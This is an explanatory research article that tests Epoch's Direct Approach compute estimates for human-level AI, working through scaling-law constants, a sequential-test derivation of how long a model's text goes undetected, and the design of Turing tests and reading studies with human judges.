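# Checking Epoch's indistinguishability-based compute estimates against Turing tests and human detection of AI text

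## The compute estimate and why human judges can test it

The Direct Approach is a method for estimating how much computation would be enough to train an AI system that performs as well as human experts. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) described it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* while working at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Their estimate depends on how much of a language model's writing a human judge would have to read before recognising that a machine wrote it. Researchers have run experiments, many of them versions of a test that Alan Turing described in 1950, in which people try to tell language models from humans. The results provide evidence about a quantity that Barnett and Besiroglu had to guess.

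### Compute, tokens and loss

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce writing, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, developers run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs had used about 10^25 FLOP when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote.

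Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Matthew Barnett's 2021 blog post *Forecasting progress in language models* explains the idea with coins. The best prediction for a fair coin gives heads and tails equal odds, so every flip carries one bit of surprise. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict. Heads carries little surprise and tails a lot, for an average of about 0.47 bits per flip. English is more like the second coin because it is partly predictable. A "u" nearly always follows a "q", but nobody can work out a whole poem from its first word. A model's loss is its average surprise per token on real text, usually measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

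Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because human writing is partly unpredictable. This remainder, which no amount of scale removes, is called the irreducible loss. Scaling laws describe how quickly real models approach it. They are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The Direct Approach uses a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published in 2022. They trained more than 400 models to fit it, according to a 2024 explainer of the method by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for AI. In this formula, loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

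A smooth loss curve is convenient for forecasting, but a loss figure alone does not show what a model can do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that while loss can follow a regular curve, performance on individual tasks sometimes improves steadily, sometimes levels off and sometimes gets worse with scale. Anyone who wants to forecast human-level AI from loss therefore has to decide which loss would count as human-level, and why.

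### From a trend line to a judge

In a 2021 post, Barnett used the unpredictability of English as the target. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated in the early 1950s that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Barnett gathered the best published results on several text-prediction benchmarks, fitted straight lines to them and calculated when each line would reach 0.6. One of his two fitting methods gave an average date of December 2024, though one benchmark gave 2034. He concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s. He also listed weaknesses: he had assumed straight lines without testing other curves, the data came from user submissions, and he had not measured the unpredictability of each benchmark's own text.

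Two years later, Barnett found a deeper fault in his earlier method. He wrote in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the 2023 blog post that introduced the Direct Approach, that the method had glossed over important details. If "human-level" means the irreducible loss, the Hoffmann formula implies that no finite amount of compute is enough, because loss approaches that value but never reaches it. He therefore placed human-level performance slightly above the irreducible loss, but the size of that gap still has to be determined.

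The Direct Approach counts a model as close enough to the floor when an expert cannot reliably tell its output from human output over a length of text that matters for the task. The distance above the floor corresponds to the average evidence each token gives about whether a human or the model wrote it. If that distance halves, a judge needs roughly twice as much text to become equally sure.

Indistinguishability is a different standard from skill at prediction, and readers of the 2023 post confused the two. One objected that people are much worse than language models at guessing the next token, so human-level loss could hardly indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett replied that the approach has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens. It depends on whether they can distinguish long model outputs from human text, which an experimenter can measure.

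### Indistinguishability implies competence

Barnett and Besiroglu's fundamental assumption is that indistinguishability implies competence, meaning that a model indistinguishable from the real thing must be at least as competent. Barnett argues that any defect in the model's competence would leave traces in its output, which a judge could use to identify the model. If no judge can identify it, it has no such defects.

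Barnett and Besiroglu use an example from programming to show how demanding the condition is. Suppose a model can generate long, new code bases that resemble those on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, in every relevant respect, including whether the code compiles into working software. Such a model has learned basic programming, at least in a functional sense. The judge they have in mind is a trained expert, with special tools and unlimited time if necessary.

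Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance as the average amount of output a judge needs to reliably tell the model from a human expert. For language models, output is measured in tokens, and "reliably" usually means with 90% confidence. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a program from another grandmaster. Almost all games finish sooner, so the judge will seldom identify the program within a single game, and they infer that it plays about as well as a grandmaster or better. The compute needed to train that program is therefore enough to produce grandmaster-level chess. The same reasoning applies to writing, with the length of a typical piece of work in place of the length of a game.

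Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes indistinguishability as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for human-level performance. A program can, for example, play Go extremely well in a style that no human would use. He describes the method's result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on scaling laws continuing to hold and the mathematical simplifications introducing little error.

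### The ceiling and the scientific paper

The result is an upper bound because closely imitating an expert probably takes more compute than is needed to match the expert's results. Developers may find a way to achieve good reasoning with less compute than it takes to train ever larger models to emulate human text. Convergence Analysis adds that AI could also transform society by some means other than the task the forecasters chose. In the interactive forecasting model that followed the paper, Epoch AI is reasonably confident that the true requirement lies below the bound for a given set of parameter values, but the bound could still be wrong if those values are wrong. Its researchers thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if AI continued along similar lines, and in July 2023 they lowered the model's estimates to allow for the difference.

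Epoch's researchers wanted to bound the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They thought software alone would most likely do this by automating science, so they chose the scientific paper as the thing to imitate. Barnett acknowledged that research involves much more than writing papers. But he reasoned that a process which reliably produces good papers, free of fraud and statistical trickery, must also be forming hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data. When commenters pointed out that science requires observing the world as well as reading about it, he agreed that capable reasoners might not have large scientific or economic effects straight away.

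The choice also gave Epoch AI a length to work with. It took the average paper to be 8.4 pages at 500 words a page, or about 5,600 tokens, and based its range for the required k-performance on that figure. The interactive model then combined the resulting compute ceiling with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Its final version gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI cautioned that these outputs were not its authors' all-things-considered views. Barnett had written in *A proposed method for forecasting AI* that the most likely outcome was that the framework would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

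He still thought it improved on existing methods. The best-known alternative was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimates the compute needed for advanced AI from the human brain and other biological comparisons. Its estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu also complained that such models forecast only the arrival of human-level AI and no earlier milestones, which leaves little to check in the meantime. A method based on detection by judges provides earlier milestones, because every existing language model should escape detection for some length of text.

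### Turing's imitation game

The idea of measuring a machine by whether a judge can identify it is much older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing proposed asking what would happen if a machine took the man's part, instead of asking whether machines can think. Later in the article, the machine plays against a man, and the interrogator must tell human from machine. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, from sonnets to arithmetic, but cannot see, hear or touch the other players, whom Turing called witnesses.

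In Turing's three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at once and picks the human. Turing also mentioned a version without the second witness and compared it to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it "parrot fashion". Researchers now use both the three-party test and a similar two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single partner and says whether it is human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a three-party experiment by Jones and Bergen in which 284 people each played eight five-minute rounds, with the interrogator following both conversations on a split screen.

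The five minutes come from Turing's prediction that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Turing did not offer this as a pass mark, but *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) observes that later writers have often treated it as one. Language models have also begun to pass by stricter standards, including the models tested in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and those tested in Finnish in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026).

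Turing recognized that a machine might think and still lose the imitation game, because its thinking could be very different from a man's. He considered this a strong objection, but one that need not trouble anybody if a machine did play the game well. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's writings, takes him to mean that success is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Barnett and Besiroglu cite the game as resting on the same premise as their own method.

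### What the experiments can test

Turing's prediction and k-performance both relate the amount of text to the judge's reliability. Turing predicted how often an interrogator would be right after five minutes of conversation, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu calculate how much text a judge needs to reach a given reliability. Given an assumption about how evidence builds up over a text, one can convert either kind of result into the other. One can therefore use a Turing test on a model of known training compute to check the length that the Direct Approach predicts for that much compute.

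Barnett and Besiroglu concede that their method "has not yet been subjected to empirical tests", but they count it as an advantage that the method is "empirically testable". They sketch an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word, at their own pace, and stop once they were 90% confident about whether a human or a machine had written it. Volunteers would earn rewards for speed and for well-calibrated confidence. The experimenters would then compare them with an ideal judge, an imagined reader who knows the exact statistics of human and machine text and makes perfect use of them. The slowdown factor is how many times more text the human needs than the ideal judge.

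The compute estimate depends heavily on that factor, because a language model needs more compute to get past sharper judges. Epoch AI lacked reliable data on how quickly trained judges recognise machine text, so it took the factor's values from an internal poll and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter in its forecasting model. Convergence Analysis tested other values in 2024. A moderately narrower range that excluded the slowest judges moved the median date for transformative AI from 2033 to 2039, and a range with judges only two to five times slower than the ideal moved it to 2076.

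The 2023 paper had also called for research on how loss relates to benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) studied a related question and found a fairly smooth relationship between compute and overall scores across 36 model sizes. This supports forecasting from compute in general, but the study involved no human judges, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the slowdown factor.

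Turing tests use human judges, though nobody designed those tests to check compute estimates. Participants chat instead of reading papers, and they usually stop when time runs out, however confident they are. Allowing for these differences, the question is whether people need about as much text to recognise real language models as the Direct Approach predicts from the models' training compute.

Answering the question starts with the prediction, a length of text for each amount of compute. The next step is to choose experiments that allow a fair comparison and examine their results, first from live chats and then from reading studies, in which people judge finished texts. Comparing these results with the prediction also requires a training-compute figure for each tested model. Any disagreement may come from the models, which differ from those the scaling law describes, or from the judges,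 who may not behave like slower versions of the ideal one. Even close agreement would not show how much a short conversation can reveal about competence at long work.

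## Working out how long a model should go undetected

Barnett and Besiroglu use a model's loss to work out how much evidence each token carries about who wrote the text. They divide the evidence a judge needs by that amount to get a number of tokens, then multiply by the slowdown factor. Critics have questioned an assumption at almost every step, and some matter far more than others.

### The evidence in each token

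A biased coin shows where the evidence comes from. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model of the coin gives heads only an 80% chance. On flips of the real coin, the model's average surprise is 0.362 nats. A perfect predictor would average 0.325 nats, which is the coin's entropy. The other 0.037 nats come from the model's error. They are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the coin and the model. A language model's loss on human text splits in the same way:

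loss = entropy of human text + D

Here D is the KL divergence per token.

D, the model's excess loss, is also the average rate at which a perfect judge gains evidence about whether flips come from the real coin or the model. The judge compares how probable each result is under the two. A head is 1.125 times as probable under the real coin, and a tail is twice as probable under the model. Averaged over flips of the real coin, the logarithms of these ratios come to 0.037 nats per flip in favour of the real coin, which is D.

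That rate applies when the real coin produces the flips. When the model produces them, the judge gains 0.044 nats per flip. Language models also have two rates, and the loss gives only the rate for human text, because developers measure it on human text. Using the loss in the formula for k-performance assumes the two rates are equal. They become nearly equal as a model gets close to human writing, but if a model sometimes writes things no person would write, a judge can detect it sooner than its loss suggests.

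### How much text an ideal judge needs

The number of tokens follows from the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work on sequential tests. The ideal judge starts with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two hypotheses, which adds the log of that ratio to the log odds. The judge stops when the log odds reach plus or minus ln(γ/(1 − γ)), where γ is the required confidence. For 90% confidence, the odds are 9 to 1 and the threshold is 2.197 nats.

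A well-calibrated judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten. The total therefore ends 2.197 nats on the correct side in 90% of cases and 2.197 nats on the wrong side in the rest, for an average of 1.758. Wald proved that this average equals the average number of tokens read times the average evidence per token. With even starting odds, Barnett and Besiroglu's general expression reduces to:

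tokens needed = (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / D = 1.76 / D at 90% confidence

For the coin, this comes to about 48 flips. A judge who wants 99% confidence needs only about two and a half times as much text.

The formula assumes that the judge's confidence lands exactly on the threshold. Sempere pointed out that it might not, for example if a model's output were nearly always indistinguishable from a person's but occasionally contained an obvious giveaway, like the misshapen hands in some AI images. If a model wrote exactly like a person except for one unmistakable slip per thousand tokens on average, its D would be 0.001, and the formula would give about 1,760 tokens. A judge reading human text would actually need about 2,200 tokens without a slip to become 90% confident, and a judge reading the model's text would stop after about 890 on average, usually at the first slip. The formula is off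 by a factor of two at most here, which fits Sempere's expectation that the assumption introduces little error.

Unlike coin flips, each word depends on the words before it. Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by treating language as a stationary ergodic process. "Stationary" means that the statistics of the text stay the same throughout, and "ergodic" means that a long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole. A theorem guarantees that, for such a process, the average surprise per token settles to a fixed value, so evidence again accumulates at a steady D per token. They concede that real language does not meet these conditions, since a word may depend on others arbitrarily far back, but they think the assumption may still be a useful approximation. Sempere also found it reasonable, though he wondered whether texts that report new scientific discoveries would fit it.

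Later measurements suggest that the approximation gets worse as texts get longer. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four small language models on web pages and recorded how surprising each character was, given the text before it. The surprise kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, or a little over 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Wikipedia articles gave a similar result, while poems seemed to reach a plateau.

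This doesn't by itself break the derivation. D is the gap between the model's loss and the entropy of the text, so it stays the same if both fall by the same amount. But Scheibner and colleagues also followed one model through training and found that its predictions from short stretches of text quickly became nearly as good as they would get, while its use of long stretches improved much more slowly. A model's remaining faults may therefore lie mostly in long-range structure, where a judge can notice them only after reading a lot of text.

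*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports a related drift in generated text. As a model wrote more, its choice of each next token became more uncertain, while its loss on human text stayed about level or fell slightly. On two of the three datasets, large models drifted about as fast as small ones. If the drift makes later tokens more revealing, the formula, which assumes a constant D, would overstate how long a model can go undetected, especially at the length of a scientific paper.

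### Allowing for human judges

Barnett and Besiroglu describe a human judge in two ways. A judge might notice all the evidence but react to it too weakly, so that each token shifts the log odds by only 1/S of what it should, where S is the slowdown factor. Alternatively, a judge might react correctly but notice only a fraction 1/S of the evidence. Someone looking at a computer-generated picture, for instance, searches for visible artefacts, although a single pixel could be strong evidence to an ideal judge. In both cases the average shift per token is D/S, so they multiply the ideal judge's number by S:

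k-performance = 1.76 × S / D

The two descriptions give somewhat different lengths. An inattentive judge who reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. A judge who underreacts by a factor of 53 has seen 53 times as much evidence as 90% confidence requires by the time they report it, so they are practically never wrong. With no wrong answers to average in, 1.76 becomes 2.20 and the predicted length grows by a quarter. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in S. The underreacting judge is psychologically odd. Sempere objected that people could notice their own slowness and correct for it, and suspected that they also take some evidence to point the wrong way.

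### A worked example

The scaling law supplies D. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss of a language model as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If E is the entropy of human text, then D is the sum of the two penalties.

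Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both inputs to the formula. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Neither Epoch nor Meta published this calculation, which assumes that the law holds for Meta's mix of training text as well as for DeepMind's.

- The size penalty is 406.4 / (4.05 × 10^11)^0.34 = 0.046 nats.
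- The data penalty is 410.7 / (1.56 × 10^13)^0.28 = 0.083 nats.
- Together they make D = 0.129 nats per token.
- An ideal judge needs 1.76 / 0.129, or about 14 tokens.
- A human judge with S = 53, Epoch's median estimate, needs about 720 tokens.

So the ideal judge would catch Llama after about ten words, and the human judge after about 540, or roughly a page. No person comes close to the ideal judge's knowledge, so the prediction for people depends almost entirely on S.

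### Checking the constants

The constants have changed since Barnett and Besiroglu used them. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), including Barnett, tried to reproduce the DeepMind fit. (Chinchilla is the model that DeepMind trained to test its law.) They did not have the original data, so they used a figure from the DeepMind paper, reading each training run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They recovered 245 runs this way, excluded five outliers in which the models had seen very little text for their size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

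Their constants differed significantly from the published ones. One cause was rounding. The comments in the DeepMind paper's source file give β as 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The other cause, which the DeepMind authors confirmed, was that their fitting program averaged errors instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. The original constants also implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla and its two other methods of analysis supported that figure. The new constants also give about 20, which is a good reason to prefer them.

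The table shows what each set of constants predicts for Llama 3.1 405B. It includes a separate fit from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used DeepMind's results on C4, a collection of web pages, and set α and β equal. The predictions are new calculations from the published constants.

| Constants | E | D for Llama (nats) | Tokens, ideal judge | Tokens, human judge (S = 53) |
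|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.129 | 14 | 720 |
| The same, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.119 | 15 | 790 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.075 | 23 | 1,240 |
| The same, with the five outliers | 1.89 | 0.059 | 30 | 1,570 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.075 | 23 | 1,240 |

The better fit therefore predicts that Llama should go undetected for about 70% longer than the original constants suggest, and the separate fit on web pages gives a similar result. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into the 2023 paper's code notebook, the forecast date for transformative AI moved earlier, and much earlier when they kept the outliers.

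Anyone repeating these calculations from Epoch AI's web page should check them against the original paper. The page gives A as 306, probably a misprint, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. Using 306 would lengthen the prediction for Llama from 720 tokens to about 790. A footnote on the page also gives "0.75 tokens/word", but the arithmetic requires 0.75 words per token.

### Whether the floor is the entropy of human text

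E changes from 1.69 to 1.82 between the two main fits. That difference of 0.12 nats is nearly as large as Llama's D under the original constants, so the calculation depends on a small difference between the model's loss and E, when E is uncertain.

The floor may also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues say that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", but their fit estimates the loss that models of one design, trained in one way, would approach with unlimited size and data. Such models might all share a defect that scale does not remove. For example, a model that takes in only a limited window of text can never learn patterns longer than that window. Barnett accepted this point. He argued that E would approach the true entropy if the family of models were rich enough, but did not expect real models to reach it.

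*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that nobody can tell from a corpus alone how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is excess, because each word appears only once in its exact context. To find out how many other words a writer might have chosen, researchers have to ask people. Similarly, Sempere called E a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by fitting the rest of the formula.

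The loss floor is still uncertain. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The lowest loss among its reference models, with up to 512 bytes of context, was 0.638. The paper repeats its analysis with a floor of about 0.638, which would leave the best model no room to improve. At four to five bytes per token, the two floors differ by 0.12 to 0.15 nats per token, again about the size of Llama's D.

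An error in E matters more for longer texts. If the true entropy were 0.02 nats below E, Llama's predicted length would fall by only 13%, from 720 tokens to about 625. But for a human judge with S = 53 to need 5,600 tokens, the length of a typical scientific paper, D must be as low as 0.017 nats, which is smaller than that 0.02 error. In the replication, E has a standard error of 0.03.

A larger error would be worse for the compute estimate. If the true entropy were 0.1 nats below E, D would never fall below 0.1 for the models that the law describes, and a human judge with S = 53 would catch any of them within about 930 tokens on average, however much compute went into training. The method would then give no finite upper bound on the compute needed for a paper-length task. The irreducible-loss objection is therefore much more serious for the forecast of human-level AI than for predictions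 about existing models, which have a larger D.

Each kind of text also has its own floor. Chinchilla's loss was 0.337 bits per byte on program code, 0.559 on abstracts of medical papers and 1.111 on a set of mathematics exercises. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to two other collections of text and obtained an E of 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia. The fit also depended on the choice of training runs, with A for Wikipedia being 239 under one experimental design and over 4 million under another.

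Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the Hoffmann law strictly applies only to the models and data in the Hoffmann paper. The data came mostly from web pages and books, so a floor for scientific papers would need its own measurements. There is some evidence that the pattern of scaling carries over between kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance between model size and training data was nearly the same for web pages and code. But this result concerns how to divide a compute budget, and it doesn't show how far above the floor the resulting model would be.

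### How much compute a longer text requires

To turn a length into an amount of compute, one has to decide how developers divide their budget between a larger model and more data. Training takes about 6 × N × T operations, so for a fixed budget C, more parameters mean fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the standard solution, which substitutes C/(6N) for T and finds the N that gives the lowest loss. At that point the size penalty and the data penalty shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. Both are proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154 with the printed Hoffmann constants. It follows that:

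k-performance is proportional to S × C^0.154

Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between compute and k-performance linear, but it is linear only when both axes are logarithmic, as on their graph. Their formula for the best model size also omits an exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues include. With the printed constants, the omission changes D by less than 0.1%.

Llama's balance of model size and training data is close enough to the optimum that compute alone gives almost the same answer. The optimal split of its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would allow about 740 tokens at S = 53, compared with 720 for the actual split. Chinchilla used about one sixty-fifth of the compute and gets about 380 tokens, which is more than half of Llama's length.

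Doubling the length requires about 90 times the compute, and a tenfold increase requires about three million times. Starting from Llama, a model would need about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to go undetected for a 5,600-token paper. With the replication's constants, the exponent rises from 0.154 to 0.178, so a tenfold increase in length requires about 400,000 times the compute, and the paper requires about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Correcting the fit lowers the compute estimate for the paper by a factor of about a hundred, although it changes the predicted length for Llama by less than a factor of two.

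The required length and the slowdown factor S affect the compute only through their ratio, so a judge who is ten times quicker, and so has an S one-tenth as large, raises the compute as much as a task that is ten times longer. Epoch AI's internal poll put the median of S at 53, with a 15th percentile of 9.8 and an 85th percentile of 290. The same poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length. Both distributions are lognormal, meaning that they are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so the implied median for the required length is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of a typical paper.

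The next table gives the compute, in FLOP, for combinations of these inputs. The figures are again new calculations, based on the printed Hoffmann constants.

| Required length | S = 9.8 | S = 53 | S = 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 10^33 | 3 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^23 |
| 5,600 tokens | 10^36 | 2 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 21,000 tokens | 6 × 10^39 | 10^35 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 222,000 tokens | 3 × 10^46 | 5 × 10^41 | 8 × 10^36 |

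The lowest and highest figures in the table are almost 23 orders of magnitude apart. The lowest is below the compute used for Chinchilla, and the highest is far beyond any plausible training run. Both inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once, but the middle column alone covers 13 orders of magnitude, and the row for a typical paper covers nearly 10. An experiment that narrowed S to within a factor of two would shrink that row's range to about two orders of magnitude. No similar experiment could settle the required length, which depends on a judgement about what counts as human-level work.

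Epoch AI also allowed for error in the scaling law, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each of the two exponents. Raising both exponents by 0.05 and keeping the other constants fixed would cut the compute for a 5,600-token paper from 2 × 10^31 to about 10^27 FLOP. Lowering both by 0.05 would increase it to about 2 × 10^37. In a real fit, errors in the constants are correlated and partly cancel, so varying the constants separately exaggerates the uncertainty.

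### Extending the law beyond its data

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Even a run at the top of both ranges would have used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used roughly 800 times that amount, and 2 × 10^31 FLOP is about 400 million times that amount.

In the original paper, Hoffmann and colleagues had already found a slight curve in the relationship between compute and the lowest achievable loss, so that lines fitted to small models and to larger ones had different slopes. They left this for future work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the same training runs well when it is fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute widened.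 On another large set of runs, *Skaling* (2026) found that the formula's errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

The same problem affects any forecast based on scaling laws, but developers rely on such forecasts anyway. Meta extrapolated its own scaling laws over four orders of magnitude of compute in its work on Llama 3. Predicting how long people take to recognise Llama means extending the Hoffmann law by about three orders of magnitude, which is within the range developers attempt. The estimate for a scientific paper extends it by more than eight, and it holds only if D falls from 0.129 to 0.017 over that range without reaching a floor that the fit missed.

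## Choosing human tests that bear on the estimate

The Direct Approach predicts how much text a judge needs to distinguish a model's writing from a human's. For Llama 3.1 405B, the prediction is 720 tokens if human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. A Turing test usually measures the percentage of interrogators who give the right verdict after a few minutes of chat. How useful that percentage is for checking the prediction depends on how the researchers ran the test.

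### What the judge reads

The judge in Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation reads text one token at a time and decides only when to stop, without asking questions. The closest human test is a reading study, in which people judge finished texts. In a live test, a good question may draw out more evidence per token than ordinary writing contains. The excess loss D is an average over ordinary text, so it is a poor guide to how a witness responds to a line of nonsense. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that interrogators who typed strange messages were among the most accurate, although most people made small talk.

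On the other hand, Barnett and Besiroglu wanted k-performance to hold against an arbitrarily strong judge, and a strong judge would surely want to ask questions. Live tests and reading studies are therefore both useful, and researchers can get both from the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* gave AI judges 557 pairs of finished transcripts from Jones and Bergen's live games. If people read the same transcripts, researchers could compare their accuracy with the original interrogators' to see how much it helps to choose one's own questions.

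The length of a test matters as much as its format, and minutes are a poor measure of length. Only the witness's words are evidence, because the interrogator wrote the rest. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. Their five-minute games had a median of 8 messages per conversation, about half of them from the witness. Four messages of 300 characters total 1,200 characters, or about 270 tokens at 4.5 characters per token. Their fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages, which raises the maximum to about 730 tokens. These maximums are new calculations for a median game. Chat messages are usually much shorter than 300 characters, so an exact figure requires counting tokens in the transcripts.

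### One witness or two

In a two-party test, the usual score is how often interrogators call the machine human. This depends partly on how well they can tell machines from people and partly on how common they think machines are. Someone who expects to meet mostly people will call a partner human when unsure.

The effect can be large. The table is for an interrogator who would be right 69% of the time if half the partners were human and the interrogator knew it. It shows what happens when that person has the same evidence but makes other assumptions. The figures are new calculations that treat the evidence as normally distributed, with means one standard deviation apart for people and machines.

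| Share of partners assumed to be human | Machine called human | Real person called human |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5% | 27% |
| One half | 31% | 69% |
| Three quarters | 73% | 95% |

The machine's score rises from 5% to 73% although its writing has not changed. In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human and has to choose, so a general tendency to say "human" applies to both witnesses and cancels out. With the evidence in this example, the machine's win rate, meaning how often the interrogator picks it as the human, would be 24% under all three assumptions.

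A two-party result is still usable if the researchers also report how often interrogators called real people human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the best version of GPT-4 was called human in 49.7% of games. The figure for real people was 66%, so the interrogators were not purely guessing. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, uses the two rates to separate a judge's sensitivity, or ability to tell the difference, from bias towards one answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pairs of short written answers. Bias can also affect a choice between two texts. The study used GPT-4 as a judge too, and it tended to choose whichever text came first, so researchers need to vary the order.

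Another reason Jones and Bergen prefer the three-party test is that the interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person instead of relying on a mental picture of how people write. They argue that a good two-party score shows only that people easily mistake a model for a human, while a 50% win rate in the three-party test makes it indistinguishable from one.

Some researchers use a benchmark other than 50%. In Turing's original proposal, the machine does well if interrogators go wrong as often as they do when a man imitates a woman. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment that included both the man's game and the machine's. This is a fair way to compare a machine's skill at deception with a person's, but it is less useful for the compute estimate because the Direct Approach compares a model's output with ordinary human output.

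### Who the judges are

Barnett and Besiroglu envisioned trained experts as judges, but most Turing tests use lay people. Jones and Bergen recruited psychology undergraduates and workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Lay judges probably need more text than experts to distinguish a model's writing from a person's. If so, a slowdown factor estimated from them is too large, and the resulting compute ceiling is too low. This is worse than a ceiling that is too high, because the estimate is meant to be an upper bound.

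Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at telling humans from AI. This is weak evidence about experts because the study compared lay people with one another. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell the two apart.

Paying participants for success gives them a reason to try. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a game in which the interrogator had to tell an acquaintance from an impersonator. A correct guess earned the interrogator and the acquaintance $5 each, and a wrong guess earned the impersonator $10. Rewarding the acquaintance for being recognisable matters because a bored human witness makes any machine look better. Jones and Bergen did not pay for accuracy but suggested trying it.

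They also gave no feedback after each round, so an interrogator who relied on a misleading cue couldn't learn that it was misleading. Barnett and Besiroglu expected judges to improve with practice, and the volunteers in their proposed word-by-word experiment would be very experienced. An untrained group may therefore show how well people do today, but the estimate depends on how well people do once they have learned what to look for.

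### What it means to pass

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing when interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. Careless judges and small samples therefore make a pass more likely. Wellyanto and colleagues tested a system that imitated a member of their team, and interrogators picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. The result was not significantly different from chance, but a 95% interval for the interrogators' accuracy runs from about 43% to 82%. The researchers rightly treat the result as only suggestive.

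A weak control shows whether the judges could have found a difference at all. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators had been guessing at random, they would have chosen ELIZA as the human in half its games, but they did so in only 23% of the five-minute ones. Random guesses are wrong half the time, so at most about 46% of those verdicts were guesses. The true share was probably lower, since some interrogators chose ELIZA for a reason, for example that it seemed too rude to be an AI.

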